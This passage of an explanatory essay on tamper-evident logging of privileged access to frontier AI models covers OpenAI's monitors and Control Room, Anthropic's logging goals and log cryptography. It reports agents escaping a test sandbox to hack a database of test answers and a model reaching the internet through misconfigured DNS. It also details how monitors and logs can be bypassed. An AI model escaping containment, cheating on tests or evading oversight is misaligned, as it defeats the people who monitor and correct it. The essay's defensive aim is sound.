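# Tamper-evident logs of who uses the most capable AI models

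## Why privileged use of AI models should leave a record, and what the record must show

An access log records who used a computer system, when, and for what purpose. Hospitals keep such logs for patient files, and police forces keep them for criminal records. AI developers can keep them for their most capable models, which a small number of employees, executives and government officials use on terms that no paying customer gets. A log of that use is of little use if the same people can edit it or bypass it. This is why there is interest in *tamper-evident* logs, which let a checker detect a change or deletion afterwards, even if nothing prevented it.

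*Privileged access* means using a model in ways that ordinary customers cannot. It includes access to unreleased models, models that do not refuse requests, exceptional amounts of computing power, and the weights themselves. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

### Four people with privileged access

Testers who ask a model to do something harmful, such as break into a dummy network, often want a helpful-only version, which the developer has not trained to refuse such requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from a test environment and broken into a database containing the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. No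 person told the models to do this, but Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* also lists what a malicious employee could do with this kind of access, such as removing a model's safety filters and directing it to carry out a large cyberattack.

An executive might use an unreleased model for company strategy. At OpenAI and Anthropic, such models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*, relaying reporting by Axios). The executive may also be able to claim extra computing power, which alone changes what a model can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose score on a mathematics competition exam rose from around 20% to around 80% when it could use more computation to answer.

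A researcher can load a model's weights onto a cluster and run them with her own script. This bypasses the software that serves customers, so that software's log will have no record of her use. She can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples she has picked, which can remove its refusals. Davidson and colleagues point out that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research.

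Officials have privileged access to an AI model when their government's version differs from the one on public sale, for instance because it refuses less. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a follow-up to its *AI-Enabled Coups*, predicts that governments will use the most capable AI for military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive police work. Suppliers are badly placed to oversee this use because government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the supplier does not keep the customer's prompts and outputs. In an August 2025 interview for AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he saw no explicit check that would stop the US executive branch from demanding models without guardrails.

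All four may have good reasons for what they are doing, and a ban would stop the safety test along with the cyberattack. The remaining question is how anyone else would find out if their reasons were bad.

### The argument for logging

Davidson and colleagues start from an extreme danger, that a handful of people could seize control of a state. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies, and any of them could refuse, stall or reveal the plan. AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, cyber offence, strategy and persuasion could do much of that work instead. The danger arises when a few people have exclusive access to systems far stronger than anyone else's, because rivals with similar systems could still hold one another in check.

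They give several reasons to expect access to narrow inside a company. As models become more dangerous, developers will probably restrict them even among their own staff. These restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who can demand unmonitored use by citing productivity or legal liability, or a head of state, who can cite national security. Automation may also reduce the number of people with access. Hundreds of researchers need the best models today to build the next ones, but once AI systems do that work, perhaps only a few senior people will still have access. Those people could also conceal how good their models are because, as of April 2025, no rule required a company to disclose the capabilities of models it used internally.

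Davidson and colleagues want models trained to refuse to take part in misuse, but they doubt that a model can always recognise it from the request. Lobbying is legal, and finding a flaw in software is the first step towards either repairing or exploiting it. A single session may look innocent, and some patterns of misuse may show only over many sessions. They therefore recommend that developers log use systematically and later review the patterns alongside each user's role and duties. A long run of searches for flaws in drone software is normal for a team contracted to secure the drones, but would be worrying if it came from the chief executive's office. They also recommend telling several trusted parties, some of them outside the company, who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power.

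A smaller, more ordinary case shows why a user's duties matter. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* alleges that he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and they have little to do with how powerful the tool was. One query about a colleague's trip would not attract attention, but comparing queries with job duties could flag a series of them from an engineer who has no part in arranging travel.

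The argument has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Review after the fact helps only where the misuser needs many harmful answers from the model. In a military system one harmful answer might be enough, and Davidson and colleagues would keep AI out of such systems until it is far more robust. The probabilities are also uncertain. Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". Even if that estimate is much too high, most of the case for logging remains, because an insider could attempt theft of the weights, spying on colleagues or unauthorised hacking with help from a model that is less than superhuman.

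### Senior insiders and the off switch

The coup argument calls for security that holds against even the most senior insiders, which a company worried only about thieves might skip. Davidson and colleagues ask for this security because they regard senior executives as the most significant threat. Executives may already hold the necessary permissions or can insist on getting them. Published practice falls short of that standard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which draws on developers' own documents, finds the fullest list of internal-access controls in a 2026 risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic limits the scope of those protections to non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders. This leaves out nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, and an executive may not need sophistication if he can tell someone to grant him access.

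The head of an AI company could presumably tell someone to switch off the log. This is the main objection to keeping one, and some evidence supports it. Davidson told AXRP that few effective checks on the heads of AI companies exist in practice. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and according to the employees, no additional security protocols followed. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. If the employees' account is right, executives can leave models without proper monitoring by declining to add a safeguard, without having to switch one off.

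Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards, but argue that removal gets harder once a safeguard is established, well justified and easy to run. A company cannot plausibly complain of lost productivity if the log doesn't slow its researchers down. Other powerful people who rely on the information will notice when it stops, and may resist. Some safeguards, such as terms written into a government contract, cannot be removed by one side alone. They also think that many would-be abusers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, so even a removable obstacle could prevent most attempts.

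The reply seems right, but only if someone outside the leader's control can see that the log has stopped. If the log sits on a company server and only the leader's subordinates read it, the leader can switch it off without consequence and without outsiders noticing. A log also works better against company insiders than against heads of state. In the AXRP interview, Davidson reasoned that an executive who secretly trained a model to be loyal to him would have to worry that training records would survive, and that someone might examine the stored weights with better tools five years later. A president who claims legal authority for each step acts openly and has less to fear from a record.

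Logging also carries legal risks. Davidson and colleagues note that a court can order a company to hand over its logs. This complicates the case for logging, because they also expect a chief executive to cite legal liability as one reason for requesting unmonitored access.

Developers could instead keep fewer dangerous models. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a developer need never produce a helpful-only model during training. Someone replied that this was plausible, and suggested that developers fine-tune a model for each test and delete the weights afterward. This would reduce the engineer's access considerably, but the executive, the official and the researcher with the weights would keep theirs, and someone would still need a record to confirm the deletions.

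### One entry in the log

The invented entry below records one session by the testing engineer. Most of its fields are based on what Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to know. The authoriser field reflects another safeguard, approval of sensitive operations by more than one person. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists this safeguard among the measures that developers should report on.

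| Field | Sample value | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Employee 4127, test engineer, cyber team | Does this work belong to her duties? Was she the one at the keyboard? |
| Authoriser | Employee 0388, head of testing | Did he have the right to approve it? Does he report to her? |
| Model version | Internal build 7, with a hash of its weights | Is this the model that the tests were meant to cover? |
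| Safeguards | Refusals off, output filter off | Did the task need both of them off? |
| Computing power | 64 chips for 3 hours (192 chip-hours) | Is that a normal amount for such a test? |
| Declared purpose | Network intrusion test, run 12 | Does a run 12 exist, and do its results? |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 21:00 to 24:00 | Why at night? What else ran just before and after? |
| Transcript hash | 7be04a… | Is the transcript on file the one from this session? |

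A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data, a string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size, from one word to a year of transcripts. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless the file is short or predictable enough to guess.

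Storing a hash lets the log commit to a conversation without containing it. The testing team can keep the transcript secure. If a reviewer later gets permission to read it, she computes its hash and compares the result with the entry. A match means that the transcript has not changed since the entry was made. If the team has deleted the transcript, or a contract forbade anyone to keep it, it can't be recovered from the hash, but the other seven fields remain and would show a good deal of suspicious use.

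A *digital signature* shows who vouched for an entry. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the private key with the hash of the entry to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and the check fails if a single character is different. An authoriser who signs the engineer's entry cannot easily claim later that he approved something else, though he can still claim that somebody stole his key.

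### Four requirements

People should rely on a log of such entries only if nobody can alter an entry unnoticed, every use is recorded, the entries are true, and someone reads them. A log can do very well on one of these requirements and fail completely on another.

Hashes and signatures mostly serve to expose alterations, but a company that holds the signing key can rewrite last month's entry and sign it again. The forgery will pass every check unless an outside party kept a hash of the original.

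*Completeness*, which means that every use that should be in the record is there, is harder to establish. The researcher who ran the weights with her own script did not alter any entries, because her use was never logged. A count from a separate source might reveal it. If the data centre's own meters show 10,000 chip-hours in a week and the log accounts for 9,000, a tenth of the computing was not recorded.

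A signed entry can still be false. The engineer typed the declared purpose herself, and her signature is valid whether or not that purpose is true. Technical fields can also be misleading. Davidson and his interviewer at AXRP discussed hashing the weights to confirm which model a company runs, and agreed that the comparison works only if the company hashes the weights it is actually running. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to have deep enough access to verify what a company shares, which amounts to checking entries against evidence outside the log.

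Someone also has to read the log, preferably someone whose job does not depend on the person whose use it records. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers whether they log all internal interactions and, separately, whether they analyse the logs for unusual patterns. Governments have the same problem with far less material. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. According to Transformer, a single science adviser in the governor's emergency services office reviews them, and the governor has no legal power to make a company act on anything the adviser finds.

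## What AI developers record about their own staff's use of models

Much of what outsiders know about record-keeping inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has made several announcements since its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals with dates. Both companies monitor, or plan to monitor, a large share of what their models do internally. It is much less clear whether either keeps a log that would let someone else see what a particular employee or executive did with a model.

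### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI was already monitoring some internal use before the breach. In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described the company's system for monitoring coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps with little supervision. After an employee's session with an agent ended, another model reviewed the agent's reasoning and tool use. It looked for actions that conflicted with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

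A review at the end of a session comes too late if the agent can do damage in the meantime. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because staff had seen failures that earlier tests missed. The company added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. By 18 August, OpenAI had designed its monitors to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

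OpenAI described a fuller version on 29 October. The checks that need the fewest resources come first. Activation probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal calculations, flag anything that might be a problem and err on the side of false alarms. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised action or cheating on a test. If it finds any, an investigating agent goes through the wider set of transcripts, checks what the test was for and can write code to examine the evidence.

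The reviewer model checks staff use of Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, without using the probes first. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever Codex condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic, along with every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It also monitors most workloads for models that it rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, a weaker system than Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said more broadly that it monitors frontier models in most settings, including "all internal deployments that use tools".

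A tool is anything that lets a model act, for instance by running code, searching files or sending messages. The firm commitment therefore applies to models that can act, while for plain conversation OpenAI promises only "most". This distinction makes sense if the worry is an agent that escapes, but less sense if the worry is an executive who wants advice on how to pressure a board member or hide a project from a regulator, because he can get that advice from a chat window without tools.

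OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is fairly weak evidence that the monitors work, since OpenAI built the expanded system after it knew what had happened. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfigured DNS service (DNS translates web names into numerical addresses) to get onto the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

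The replay also shows that OpenAI's recording in July was good enough to trigger an alarm, so the company apparently had the warning signs for more than a day without any person or automated system noticing them.

### Control Room

Another OpenAI system, Control Room, is closer to an access log, although the company built it to stop jobs in an emergency. Announced in November, it tracks jobs on the company's research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the procedure. When a researcher starts a job, her code requests a unique ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine, the shared software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ordered a stop, the engine rejects the request. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the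 engine temporarily stores Control Room's recent answers to cope with the volume of requests. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough to run.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers' own code is scattered and changes constantly. This is also a good choice for record-keeping, because a researcher can delete logging code from her own script but can't get output from the engine without an ID.

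If Control Room goes down, the engine refuses every request. The head of a company could have the log switched off, but that would halt research across the company, and many people would notice. He could first tell engineers to change the rule, but those engineers would know he had done so.

A researcher who ran the weights on other software would bypass Control Room. An ID identifies a job, so it helps to hold someone responsible only if the company also keeps a reliable record of who started that job and who approved it.

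### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in the version of 19 October 2026, sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants to keep comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Its reasons include preventing theft and sabotage, and making sure that nobody has manipulated a model's training.

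The phrase "development activities" would naturally cover a researcher who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, or one who slips in training data to make a model secretly loyal to him. It is less clear whether it covers an executive who asks an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign, because he is using a model, and whether that counts as development depends on how Anthropic defines the phrase.

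Anthropic's roadmap also includes the goal of a system that automatically investigates attacks by looking across many users and sessions. This is closer to the pattern-spotting that Davidson and colleagues recommend. The system will start with cyberattacks on some Anthropic products, which mostly means watching customers.

Anthropic warns that these targets may change, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it. Since the spring, it has finished, ahead of schedule, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, moved a deadline for security research from May to September, and retired a goal on checking that its models follow their written principles.

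In March Anthropic completed an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. In May it decided not to set a new public goal for retention, saying it already had a major project under way for certain future models and that internal processes would keep the project moving. They may do so, but outsiders no longer have a deadline to hold the company to.

### Watching a model and logging a person

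A monitor checks activity and raises an alarm if something looks wrong, while a log records the activity either way. The difference matters a lot with insiders, because a pattern may emerge only months later, when a reviewer has a new reason to look. If a company monitors everything but discards whatever passed the check, that reviewer will have little to examine.

Monitoring models also requires a different definition of wrongdoing from logging people's use of them. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents had done things that nobody asked for, so its reviewers look for a model that deceives, cheats or exceeds its authority. The March system compared the agent's behaviour with the user's intent. If an employee asked an agent to gather everything in the company's files about a colleague's private meetings, and the agent did so, it would pass that test. A reviewer could see that the request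 itself was wrong only if she knew who made it and what that person's job was.

However, OpenAI's March system also checked for breaches of company rules, and such a request might well break one. The same transcripts could serve both purposes if the company attached names and job roles to them. But a company worried mainly about its models has less reason to keep uneventful sessions, or to make sure that someone other than the user's boss can read them.

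### The engineer who asked about meeting rooms

The case against the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is a rare public example of internal AI records being used against a member of staff. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below is what prosecutors allege.

Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports that between 17 August and 16 September he asked an AI productivity tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff, and requested the day's list of meetings in one room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he also asked about building addresses, room capacities and calendars.

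The tool was Codex, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times. He allegedly asked it repeatedly about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. He looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, and later for any internal context, such as messages on Slack, the company's chat system. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* cites investigators' report that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

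So OpenAI had these questions on file, with dates, and could connect them to one employee. But they do not seem to have alerted OpenAI in time. OpenAI found the recording device on 30 September, during what Antena 3 describes as a routine check, and says it traced the employee from the device. Prosecutors say that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he asked Codex his first questions before he made any of those recordings.

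It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI missed something obvious, since many engineers must ask where meetings are. Without knowing how many colleagues asked similar questions, one can't tell whether an alarm sensitive enough to catch him would also have flagged many of them.

The questions he allegedly asked about the device came from a chatbot account associated with his wife, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). They concerned how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. A log of staff use would normally miss them because they involved a different account and no privileged access. Prosecutors would also have to show who typed them.

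Camera footage supplied some of the missing evidence. The conference room had no camera when the device was placed there, but other cameras had filmed him near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and it allegedly filmed him checking behind the television where the device had been. Prosecutors later told the court that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices.

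It is still unclear why he did it, if he did. His lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond in November and said there was "no spy story" at that point, after prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though his lawyers intend to ask for a delay.

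The case is also an easy one for logging in one respect. OpenAI was the alleged victim and the suspect was a fairly ordinary employee, so the company had strong reason to find its records and give them to the FBI. A company would have much less reason to do so if its chief executive had asked the questions.

### The change to Grok's instructions

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved a record of changes to a model. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X had asked about something else. xAI said on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. According to the company, the person made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and bypassed its review process for such changes.

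xAI could evidently reconstruct what had changed and roughly when. Its statement gave no name, so readers could not tell whether the person was junior or senior. They also had to take the company's word that the change was unauthorised, because xAI held the only record.

Someone with enough access bypassed the review process, and a log can fail in the same way. Users caught the problem because Grok's answers were so strange. A subtler instruction, such as one that slanted answers about a single politician, could have gone unnoticed for much longer. xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, to set up round-the-clock monitoring and to publish Grok's prompts. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but they still need some assurance that the published prompt is the one in use.

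### Whose agent was it?

Logging individual people's use of models gets harder once agents enter most of the commands. An employee who starts an agent may give it her credentials, the passwords or digital keys that identify her to other systems. The agent can then open files, launch jobs and start further agents. If they all use her credentials, the log records everything they do under her name.

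The test engineer from the sample entry, employee 4127, might ask an agent at 21:00 to summarise last week's results. If the agent then starts two helpers, and one of them opens a folder about the chief executive's travel at 21:06, a log based only on credentials would read "employee 4127 opened the folder", whether she asked for it, the helper went beyond its task, or someone had stolen her credentials.

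To tell these apart, the company would have to give every agent its own identity and record who or what started it and with which instruction. The entry would then show that employee 4127 started agent A, agent A started agent C, and agent C opened the folder. A reviewer could trace the instructions back to the first mention of the folder. If that was in the engineer's own message, she would need to explain why.

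This would not always produce an answer. Agents sometimes follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a document they read. An employee can also word a request loosely, let the agent take the improper step, and then blame the agent. Conversely, an employee might be blamed for something her agent did unprompted.

The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can stray far from the job they were given. According to The Tribune, the models used a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet, then gained wider permissions and moved through OpenAI's research systems. An access log would naturally name the person at OpenAI who set up the test, but no person had told the agents to attack anyone. A useful log entry would have to record the person responsible for a job separately from the source of each instruction.

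Agents will probably account for a growing share of the entries. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months, and that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. Human reviewers cannot read all the records, so both companies rely, or plan to rely, on AI to read them. This is a problem if the model reading the records has the same faults as the model it is checking, or if an insider can alter its instructions, as someone altered Grok's.

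### Tampering, deletion and executives

Anyone relying on these records would need to know whether an insider could change them unnoticed, who can delete them, and whether they cover the most senior people. The announcements described above do not settle these points.

That does not prove bad practice, since some secrecy about defences is reasonable. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its defences, and gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. It also now signs its internal token traffic (the stream of text fragments going in and out of its models), so it clearly takes tampering seriously in at least one place. But a company could state which roles can delete a log entry, and whether anyone outside the company would find out, without helping a thief much.

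Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase "all internal Codex traffic" includes the chief executive's, but what happens after an alert matters more. The system notifies human responders, who presumably work for the company and so, indirectly, for him. OpenAI also mentions a more independent body, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may oversee decisions about whether the protections around a model are sufficient. To oversee an executive as well, the committee, or someone else he cannot dismiss, would have to receive the alerts about his own use.

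## How cryptography reveals that a log has been altered

A board committee investigating a chief executive's use of a model would have to rely on a log kept by people who work for him. Cryptographers have worked since the 1990s on logs that reveal tampering, even by the people who store them. The simplest design links the entries with hashes. Later designs also destroy old keys, or arrange the hashes in a tree.

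### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry also covers the hash stored with the entry before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and Cᵢ is the resulting link. Each link depends on the one before, so the latest link depends on every entry so far.

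A simplified version of the chain can be computed on a pocket calculator. Instead of using a real hash function, it multiplies the previous link by 31, adds the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new link. The chain starts from 1. The entries below are the chip-hours used in five sessions, and the third is the test engineer's 192. Suppose someone changes that entry to 92.

| Entry | Original chip-hours | Original link | Chip-hours after the edit | Link after the edit |
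|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 12 | 43 |
| 2 | 40 | 376 | 40 | 376 |
| 3 | 192 | 881 | 92 | 781 |
| 4 | 8 | 400 | 8 | 291 |
| 5 | 25 | 461 | 25 | 73 |

A checker who recomputes the chain gets 781 for the third link, but the stored link is 881. If the culprit changes the stored link to 781, the fourth link no longer matches, and correcting that link breaks the next one, and so on to the end of the chain. The toy rule is easier to cheat than SHA-256, because 1,189 chip-hours would give the same link as 192.

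*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain of this kind in a system that decides which tools an AI agent may use. Each row also has a sequence number. A checking program reports the first break it finds and whether a missing number, a wrong predecessor or a changed row caused it. The program needs a fixed rule for turning each row into bytes, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash of an unaltered entry.

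However, an administrator who can write to the log can also repair the chain after an edit. The rule is public, so he can change 192 to 92 and recompute the last three links. The edited columns of the table then form a valid chain, and only someone who noted the final link, 461, before the edit can tell that it is not the original. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges this limit, and its system gives operators the latest hash so they can store it elsewhere.

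### Keys that the machine destroys

An intruder can't recompute the chain if doing so requires a secret she doesn't have. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag that a program computes from the data and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key. But the logging machine needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine would normally find it there.

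Cryptographers solved this by having the machine replace the key after every entry and destroy the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who published their work in 1997, with first defining the property that this achieves. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, set out a similar design. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. After each entry, the logging machine computes

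Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

and wipes Aᵢ. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a machine that holds key 1,001 cannot recover key 1,000. The trusted machine still has A₀ and can work forwards to any key it needs.

An intruder who takes over just after entry 1,000 finds only key 1,001. She can write whatever she likes from then on, but to alter entry 700 undetected she would need key 700, which has been deleted. She cannot read the old entries either, because Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each one with a second key derived from the deleted one.

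This works only if the machine destroys the key before an intruder takes control. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) explains that many systems hold new events in a queue before writing them to disk, so an intruder who gains full control quickly can alter the record of her own break-in while it is still in the queue. The paper's system, Nitro, computes the tag for each event immediately, inside the core of the operating system, and then replaces the key.

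A larger difficulty for AI companies is that the design assumes the machine is secure until someone breaks into it. A company's administrator may have had access from the first entry and could have copied A₀ before the machine wiped it. Whoever runs the trusted machine could also forge entries, since the key that checks a MAC can also make one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography, which would let an outside auditor check the log without being able to write in it, but the administrator could still copy the first private key.

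### Cutting off the end

In a *truncation attack*, an intruder deletes the end of the log and may not need to forge anything. If entries 990 to 1,000 record her break-in, she can delete them, and the remaining 989 entries will still have valid links and MACs, so the log will seem to stop earlier.

Plain hash chains have a similar gap. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 to test a system that records the actions of AI agents. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because each entry in their design stores the hash of the one before it, and no later entry stores the hash of the last.

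To guard against truncation, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing record and destroy the last key when a log ends. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 989 can't write a closing record in position 990, because key 990 is gone. Ma and Tsudik object that this leaves a log unprotected while it is still open, because the trusted machine has no record of how many entries the log should contain. An AI company could shorten this unprotected period by closing the log and starting a new one every hour.

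Ma and Tsudik's remedy is a single running tag for the whole log. Each time the machine adds an entry, it folds that entry's MAC into the running tag, then erases both the MAC and the previous tag. After 1,000 entries, only the tag for all 1,000 exists. To pass off the first 989 as the whole log, the intruder would need the tag from entry 989, which she can't recompute without the old keys.

A failed check shows that something has changed but not what. Zhao and colleagues therefore save copies of the running tag from time to time, so that an auditor can find the last point at which the log was sound. They encrypt those copies because an intruder could otherwise put an old tag back and delete every entry written after it.

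Ma and Tsudik also found a flaw in how Schneier and Kelsey check a log that is still in use. The verifier checks the chain and sends only the last link and its MAC to the trusted machine. An intruder can rewrite an old entry, recompute the links and compute a new MAC for the last one with the key she found, and the trusted machine will approve it. The machine would detect the change only after receiving the whole log and checking every entry's MAC.

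### The Merkle tree

Long chains also take a lot of work to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the operator has to send everything between that entry and the latest link. Crosby and Wallach put the average at 40 million hashes for a log of 80 million entries. Auditors who face that much work will check rarely or leave the checking to someone else.

Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree instead. They also assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the first entry, which is the right assumption for a company recording its own executives. Here is a tree for eight sessions, built with the same toy rule. Each number above the bottom row is the remainder when 31 times the number to its lower left, plus the number to its lower right, is divided by 997.

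```
Top hash                      656
                     /                 \
Halves             786                 218
                 /     \             /     \
Pairs          412     975         835     255
              /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
Chip-hours   12   40 192   8     25   60 5   100
Entry         1    2   3   4      5    6 7     8
```

A real tree would hold hashes of the full entries in its bottom row, and it would hash entries and pairs slightly differently so that nobody could pass one off as the other.

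An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the top hash, 656, and wants to confirm that entry 3 is 192. The operator sends her three numbers, 8, 412 and 218. She combines 192 with 8 to get 975, then 412 with 975 to get 786, then 786 with 218 to get 656, which matches the top hash. The only other entry she sees is entry 4, and in a real tree she would see only its hash. If the operator had changed entry 3 to 92, the same steps would have given 268.

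A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor noted the top hash when the log had only six entries. Crosby and Wallach put a blank where a branch is still empty. With a blank of 0, the right half was then 960 and the top hash was 401. To connect 401 to today's 656, the operator sends 786, 835 and 255. The auditor makes two calculations:

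- For the old log, she combines 835 with the blank to get 960, then 786 with 960 to get 401.
- For the new log, she combines 835 with 255 to get 218, then 786 with 218 to get 656.

Both top hashes can be correctly computed using the same hash for entries 1 to 4 (786) and the same hash for entries 5 and 6 (835). The first six entries are therefore the same in both logs.

Suppose the operator changed entry 3 to 92 after the auditor noted 401. The left half becomes 677 and the new top hash becomes 268. If he sends 786, the old top hash comes out right but the new one comes out as 656. If he sends 677, the new one comes out right but the old one comes out as 13. He could search for three other numbers that satisfy both calculations because this rule is so simple, but nobody knows how to find such numbers for SHA-256.

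Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree, so an inclusion proof for a log of n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. That is 10 hashes for 1,024 entries, 20 for about a million, and 30 for about a billion. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a proof of 30 hashes is 960 bytes long. A consistency proof contains at most about twice as many hashes as an inclusion proof.

The proofs in Crosby and Wallach's prototype were longer, averaging 3,100 bytes in a log of 80 million entries, partly because each hash came with extra data for searching. Such data could be very useful to someone reviewing privileged access. Each point in the tree could store the largest chip-hour figure beneath it, and the hash above would cover that figure too. If the auditor then asked for every session over 150 chip-hours, the operator could skip the right half of the example by showing that its largest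 figure is 100, but could not omit the 192 chip-hour session without being detected. The same method works for a yes-or-no label, such as "refusals off".

It also lets an operator delete old entries by an agreed rule and prove that they deleted nothing else. In one test, Crosby and Wallach purged 98% of the log, keeping only the entries from a single computer. A company that must discard routine sessions after a year could do so without gaining an excuse to discard embarrassing ones.

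### Sending the top hash outside

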